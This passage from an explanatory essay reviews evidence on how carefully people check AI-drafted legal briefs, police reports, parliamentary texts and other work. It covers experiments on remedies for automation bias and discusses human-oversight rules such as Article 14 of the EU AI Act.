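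In August 2025, federal judge Alison Bachus sanctioned a lawyer in Arizona over a brief that cited 19 cases. According to the ruling, quoted by Cronkite News (2025), 12 of them were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three of the cases didn't exist, but each had a case number and the initials of a real judge on the Arizona court. Citations follow a standard format, so a model can easily produce one that looks right. A lawyer who assumes that a correctly formatted citation refers to a real case is making the same mistake as a reader who assumes that fluent prose was written with care.

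Looking up a case is much easier than writing a brief, but it catches errors only if someone does it. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that such filings have persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Specialised research software doesn't fully solve the problem, because some of it uses AI that also makes errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

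These cases show that some people sign filings without opening the sources they cite, but not how common this is. Charlotin says that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. If the 2,184 cases came from a million such filings, about 0.2% led to a ruling about invented material, compared with about 11% if they came from 20,000. Court records also don't include the invented citations that lawyers find and delete before filing.

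The growth of the list is just as hard to interpret. Lawyers may have become more careless, or more of them may be using AI with the same amount of care. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have learned to look for invented cases. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) points out that the list is less than definitive because people contribute the cases themselves. Wider publicity could therefore also make it longer. The list includes people who represented themselves and had no legal training, so not every entry shows a professional failing in their duty.

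### Police reports without a first draft

Some American police officers use Draft One, an Axon product that turns body camera audio into a written report. It uses a version of ChatGPT and does not use the video. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the draft contains bracketed prompts for details that the officer should add, but she can delete them instead. She then signs a statement that she has reviewed the report and made the necessary edits, and pastes the text into her own report. When she closes the window, the draft disappears.

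Without the AI drafts, it is almost impossible to study how officers review them. The researchers in Irvine could compare drafts with final notes because the hospital's software had kept both. An auditor who has only the final police report can't tell whether the officer or the model wrote a sentence, or whether the officer removed ten mistakes or none. A defence lawyer who wants to question the officer about the report has the same problem.

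Axon defends discarding the AI drafts by saying that police have never kept interim versions of ordinary reports, according to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. The company also says that officers remain responsible for every report and that its system records when someone has used Draft One. But an officer writes every version of an ordinary report herself, whereas Draft One writes the first version for her, so discarding it removes the only evidence of what she added or changed.

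The time officers spend on reports is weak evidence of how carefully they check AI drafts. A randomized trial in one police department found that officers with an AI drafting tool didn't write reports any faster, according to the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group that is critical of such tools. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found that review reduced the time saved. The department's deputy chief pointed out that the draft misses anything an officer saw but didn't say aloud. Review may have been slow because officers were checking carefully, or only because they had a lot of missing material to type.

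Two agencies require officers to declare that the report accurately represents their "recollection of the reported events", according to wording that EFF obtained. But even a careful officer who reads the draft before writing down what she remembers may adjust her memory to fit it, much as people in the choice blindness experiments moved towards answers they had never given. Signing the declaration can't prevent this. No study has tested the effect with police drafts, but agencies could easily avoid it by having officers write a few lines from memory first.

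### Model-written text in parliaments

Politicians also put their names to texts drafted by other people and now by models. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI in written statements to the UK Parliament and in motions by members of Sweden's parliament. None of the texts disclosed any use of a model. Official guidelines recommend disclosure but don't require it.

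The researchers took 1,400 texts in each language from before ChatGPT's release, had a model summarize them, and had models write new texts from the summaries. They then trained a program to distinguish the original texts from the AI-written ones. It gives each word and pair of words a positive weight if it is typical of the models and a negative one if it is typical of people, and it labels a text as AI-written if the weights add up to zero or more. In a test on separate paragraphs, it correctly classified 95.0% of those in English and 97.2% of those in Swedish.

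Those are good results, but the program also labelled 6.2% of the human-written English paragraphs as AI. At that rate, if errors are independent, a human-written statement with ten paragraphs has a 47% chance of having at least one wrongly labelled. The researchers therefore counted only paragraphs with a high score when they looked for single AI-written paragraphs in recent texts. They also classified each text as a whole, which gives the program more words to analyze. The earliest period in the table predates ChatGPT, so any detections in it are presumably false.

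| Texts | What the program classified as AI | Earliest period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statements | The whole text | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| UK statements | At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions | The whole text | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Swedish motions | At least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

False alarms at the original rate can't explain such a large increase. If 2.4% of human-written UK statements still trigger a false alarm, roughly 13% of the statements from early 2026 contain a paragraph that really resembles the models' writing. But the false alarm rate may have changed. The UK figure for paragraphs had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November that year. Chance or a change in the statements' topics or style could explain that small rise. The program may also miss thoroughly edited AI text, since the researchers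 trained it on unedited text.

Detectors' failure to catch edited text matters most when judging how carefully politicians review AI drafts. A member who rewrites a draft until it expresses her own position may escape detection, while one who reads every word and finds nothing to change will be detected. Detection also cannot identify who approved the text without reading it. It shows that model-written wording is entering parliamentary records under politicians' names, and that readers cannot tell which statements to ask about.

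### What workers say about their own checking

In surveys, people can report thinking that leaves no trace in a document. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it, such as writing an email or looking something up. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically, and rated how confident they were that the AI could do the task and that they could do it without AI. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks.

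They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. Lijo's model would predict the first result, because a reviewer who expects fewer errors has less reason to check. But the survey can't show that confidence in the AI causes people to think less.

People may trust AI more with tasks that need less thought. Suppose an accountant trusts a model to alphabetize a client list but not to give tax advice. She checks the advice and not the list because a mistake in the advice would be much more serious. Her answers would fit the correlation even if her confidence had no effect on how much she checked. Lee and colleagues accounted for the broad type of task, but not for how serious a mistake would have been.

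The effect could also run the other way. People who check AI output closely will find mistakes and lose confidence in it, so those who stay confident may be the ones who never check. People who think of themselves as competent may also rate their own ability highly and say that they think critically, whether or not they do. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change people's confidence, for example by giving randomly chosen groups different information about a model's accuracy, and then count the errors each group missed.

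The survey also depends on people recognizing and remembering their own critical thinking. The researchers gave participants examples before they answered, such as checking the tone of an email, which may have led some to count fairly minor checks. Others may have judged a draft carefully, found it good and forgotten that they had judged it.

A newer survey of 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye, *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), suggests that how people work with AI may matter more for critical thinking than their confidence in working with it. Students' confidence was associated with how much practical experience they had, but it didn't directly predict whether they reported critical thinking. Experience was linked to critical thinking only indirectly, through how far students divided the work with the AI and how actively they reworked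 its output. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues, because confidence in working with an AI differs from confidence that the AI can do the task alone.

The finding about reworking output is also less informative than it sounds. Akgun and Toker defined critical thinking as evaluating the quality and reliability of what the AI produced, which is close to what people do when they rework it, so students who report one will tend to report the other. Like Lee's survey, this one collected all its answers at a single point in time and included no check of the students' work, so a student who reworked every draft but kept all its errors would count as a critical thinker.

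## Experiments on ways to keep reviewers attentive

People can rework a draft thoroughly and still leave its errors in place, so asking reviewers whether they were careful is a poor test of a remedy for weak review. Researchers have tried changing when reviewers form their own view, what they are held accountable for, how long a check takes and what they can compare the draft with. The most informative experiments measure how often reviewers accept correct output as well as how often they accept incorrect output.

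### Deciding first and giving reasons

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three kinds of forcing with ordinary AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was correct for 75% of the meals. People saw these suggestions immediately in the ordinary versions, but in the forcing versions they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

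When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary versions and 48% with forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary versions and 27% with forcing. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong picks. The three kinds of forcing didn't reliably differ, so these results give no reason to think that deciding first works better than waiting.

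Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right. If that trade-off held elsewhere, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough estimate from one task, but it suggests that forcing makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a right one.

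Participants were almost as willing to use the forcing versions regularly as the other versions, despite forcing's reputation for annoying people, and the small difference could be due to chance. They did rate the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). More worryingly, people who liked or trusted a version more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might remove the safeguard.

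The benefit also went mainly to people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. Shaw and Nave found that such people already follow fewer of an AI's wrong answers, so the people who most need forcing may benefit least from it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

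Forcing reviewers to think before they decide has had mixed results with AI-written drafts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed five drafts and the plans behind them, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their final verdict, some had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to imagine what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who imagined changes, but neither group differed reliably from people who just clicked "Proceed".

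The paper nevertheless recommends the question about assumptions. But in its own statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered that question were less likely than the "Proceed" group to judge the drafts correctly. All the participants had also rated how ready the draft was before they reached the questions, so they had already formed a first impression.

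Asking for written reasons has produced the clearest success so far. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short proposal for analysing data, then showed them eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound. The others cited a made-up theory with made-up references, recommended irrelevant data, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, or proposed a structure that didn't suit the document. In the main comparison, all 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

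Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86%, compared with 81% for the others), though that difference could be due to chance. Requiring reasons therefore made students more selective without making them more suspicious in general, but it took more time. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who gave reasons typically spent about five minutes on their decisions, compared with two for the others.

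Many of the reasons were shallow. One student accepted the suggestion with invented references, giving the reason "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same three words. Students usually identified the problem when they rejected the illogical conclusion, but often rejected the irrelevant data and the unsuitable structure as merely unnecessary. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows what effect requiring reasons has, but not how the requirement produces that effect.

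The resident from the budget example can't use this method directly, because a finished proposal isn't divided into eight separate suggestions. The city would first have to list what the model had added to her one line, such as the volunteers and the parks budget, and then ask why she wanted to keep each addition. If the same model wrote the list, it might leave out additions it had treated as obvious.

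Asking a reviewer to write down her own view before she sees the draft seems simpler, but nobody appears to have tested this against showing her the draft first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But that result concerns average accuracy on questions with a right answer. All the writers in Röttger's study set out their opinions first and still left most drafts unedited, so deciding first doesn't guarantee careful review.

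### Making people answer for their decisions

People are accountable when they expect to justify their work to someone who can judge it. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different parts of a simulated flight. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, didn't have the same benefit. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues also found less bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance. An office that judges reviewers by how many drafts they clear in an hour is therefore holding them accountable for speed when it should hold them accountable for accuracy.

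Accountability had less effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, imposed it on airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant change in performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, check and avoid errors anyway. The pilots may also have felt strongly responsible before the experiment, in which case imposing accountability would have had little further effect.

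Holding people accountable may reduce errors more when an aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more errors than those with the 80% aid, but only when they were not held accountable.

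No experiment seems to have varied whether reviewers of AI-written text are held accountable. In Kim and colleagues' studies, people who had to think aloud while using ChatGPT opened its sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for people who worked online in a later experiment. Having to talk through one's reasoning may encourage checking, though the two groups also used different systems and did different tasks.

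It is also unclear what the resident would be accountable for. The city could ask her to defend the cost of the computers, but it shouldn't make her defend her priorities to an official, because she might then approve whichever draft was easiest to justify.

### Making errors easier to find

Links to sources should make an answer quicker to check, but only for people who open them. In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, although most participants never opened one. Some of the benefit may have come from participants who distrusted answers because they had no sources, as several wrote that they did. A model could defeat this caution by always supplying a link.

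Making people open the sources might not be enough either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the physicians who switched from right answers to the AI's wrong, cited ones had judged that the citations supported the AI. Either they misread the evidence, or they had already begun to believe the AI and so read the evidence as supporting it.

Another approach is to highlight the passages a reviewer should check. A model assigns a probability to each word it produces, and software can colour the words with low probabilities. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared this with two other changes to advice from GPT-4o. Its 400 participants answered LSAT logic questions, saw the advice, half of which was wrong, and could then change their answers. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

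| What the advice looked like | People who followed it when it was right | People who followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer and explanation | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left for the reader to work out | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting made people less likely to follow wrong advice. They also appeared less likely to follow right advice, though that difference could be due to chance. None of the changes made people reliably more accurate overall.

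Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, got nearly the opposite result when 192 people answered difficult medical questions. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73% but didn't improve accuracy. Another version broke the answer into steps and showed the model's uncertainty about each one. People who used it searched the web and opened links less often, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked.

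The results may differ because people in the LSAT experiment had already committed to an answer, and the highlighting gave them a reason to keep it. People who saw the medical answers first may have assumed the unmarked words were safe to trust. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty within a text, warns against this inference. Its method finds the least uncertainty where a model repeats the same false claim every time, so those claims stay unmarked.

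Highlighting the supporting facts has a similar weakness. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers in which a model had marked the facts it used. They recognized 84% of the right answers as right but only 55% of the wrong ones as wrong, hardly better than guessing. The highlighting tended to make them believe an answer was right.

Software can mark exactly what a model changed by comparing two versions, without having to predict where the model is wrong. *AnchoredAI* (2025) tested something close to this by attaching an AI's comments to particular passages instead of putting them in a chat window. Writers made more selective edits, pasted fewer words and felt more in control, and their revisions were about as good. The study doesn't show that they caught more errors. No experiment seems to have measured whether marked changes help people notice when a model drops a "perhaps". Marking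 probably would help after a grammar edit, but when a model turns one line into four paragraphs, nearly everything is new, and marking it all would help the resident very little.

### Showing an alternative

A second draft with the opposite position can reveal a choice that isn't visible in the first. If the resident saw one proposal with volunteers and another with paid staff, she would know that somebody had to choose between them, which she has no prompt to ask about when she sees only one draft. Showing a second draft is therefore one of the few remedies that directly address omissions.

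The best evidence comes from factual questions, where arguments on both sides made people less likely to accept a model's wrong answers but also reduced the benefit they got from its right ones. Merely listing other possibilities can have the opposite effect. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in which a model explained its diagnoses to physicians in different ways. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use routinely, increased the risk that physicians would follow a wrong suggestion. A longer list may look thorough even though it gives the reader no argument against the first item.

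A critic's note would take less time to read than a second draft. The closest test of such a note is the trial in which physicians did better when they saw a coloured rating of each AI recommendation. Unlike a rating, a note could show the reader what to worry about as well as how much.

Nobody appears to have tested opposed drafts or critics' notes on statements of people's own opinions. The city would also have to decide which alternatives to show. A model may write one proposal with volunteers and one with paid staff but take the money from the parks budget in both. Comparing them would then draw the resident's attention away from the funding, which she would have objected to.

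### Planting errors and giving feedback

Someone who reviews hundreds of good drafts gets little practice at finding errors and has little reason to expect one. Planting errors could give reviewers both practice and a reason to expect errors, as long as they learn afterwards what they missed. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into scans of real luggage and then notifies the screener that they were a test.

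Many experiments with language models have used planted errors to measure attention, but none seems to have tested whether planted errors, combined with feedback, keep reviewers of AI drafts attentive. Tao and colleagues came close with a teaching exercise in which students received flawed suggestions and later discussed their decisions in class, but they didn't test afterwards whether the exercise had helped. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received feedback and a bonus, but the experiment didn't separate their effects.

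Feedback would accumulate slowly if planted errors were rare. If an office plants an error in one of every 50 drafts, a reviewer has to go through 2,000 drafts to see 40 planted errors. If she catches 28 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%, and it may be lower for errors the model makes itself.

Planting errors more often would speed up the learning but waste more time. With the figures in Lijo's example, a reviewer who treats planted errors like real ones should check each draft for about nine minutes if 5% contain an error. If nearly all of those errors are planted and only 0.5% of drafts contain a real one, nine minutes of checking prevents about two and a half minutes of damage. The office might do better to plant errors in occasional training sessions. It would also need a reliable way to remove planted errors that reviewers missed, or false statements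 would reach patients or courts.

### Why warnings usually do less

Most of these remedies make reviewers do something with a particular claim or give them something specific to look at. General warnings do neither, which may be why they failed to reduce either the influence of slanted autocomplete or the approval of exaggerated drafts. Every student in the experiment by Tao and colleagues saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

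The reminder in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* is an exception. It was the only change in that experiment that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice on the LSAT questions, though it didn't do so when people estimated the number of objects in a picture. Each person answered only two questions of each type, so they had no time to get used to the reminder. LSAT questions also contain everything needed to solve them, so a person who took the reminder seriously could act on it at once. A writer who learns that AI tends to exaggerate opinions has no similar way to act on that knowledge.

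Telling reviewers who wrote a text also gives them general information, but in Hazra's experiment it seemed to reduce the editing of human-written abstracts, perhaps because people hesitated to rewrite an expert's work. An editor may learn little from being told that a model wrote a text if she already suspected it or doesn't know what kind of mistake to expect. On this reading, disclosure changed how much people respected the author but did not help them find errors.

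### Laws that rely on human review

Governments often respond to the risk of machine error by requiring a person to review the output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the output too much, which the article calls automation bias.

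These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A tool that helps residents write budget proposals probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

A pop-up warning provides awareness, but a company that used one to meet this part of Article 14 would be relying on one of the weaker remedies. The article allows for better ones, since it calls for suitable interface tools, which could include requests for reasons or links to evidence. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, it generally requires two people to verify each match separately. Separate verification matters because Skitka's two-person crews, who monitored the same aid together,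 made as many errors as people working alone. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies make a flawed system look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge, and they let agencies and vendors blame that person when something goes wrong. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". It cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the law draws too simple a line between automated and human decisions, because automation bias can distort a decision that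 a person formally makes.

One reply is that review isn't always hopeless and that people can test and improve it. Requiring reasons cut students' acceptance of flawed suggestions by more than a third, and an agency could run the same kind of trial on its own staff before adopting a system. Green's position allows for such trials, so the disagreement is mostly about who has to prove what, and when. Green proposes that agencies should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that their plans for human oversight have empirical support, and that the public should be able to review and reject that case.

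The reply is weaker against the charge that oversight makes bad systems look respectable. Students who gave reasons still accepted two in five flawed suggestions, and an agency could advertise the improvement while saying little about the remaining errors. It could also plant errors that are easy to find, or test reviewers with ten cases a day and then give them a hundred. A rule that required testing would have to specify who chooses the errors and what workload reviewers have during the test, and make the agency publish the share of errors they missed.
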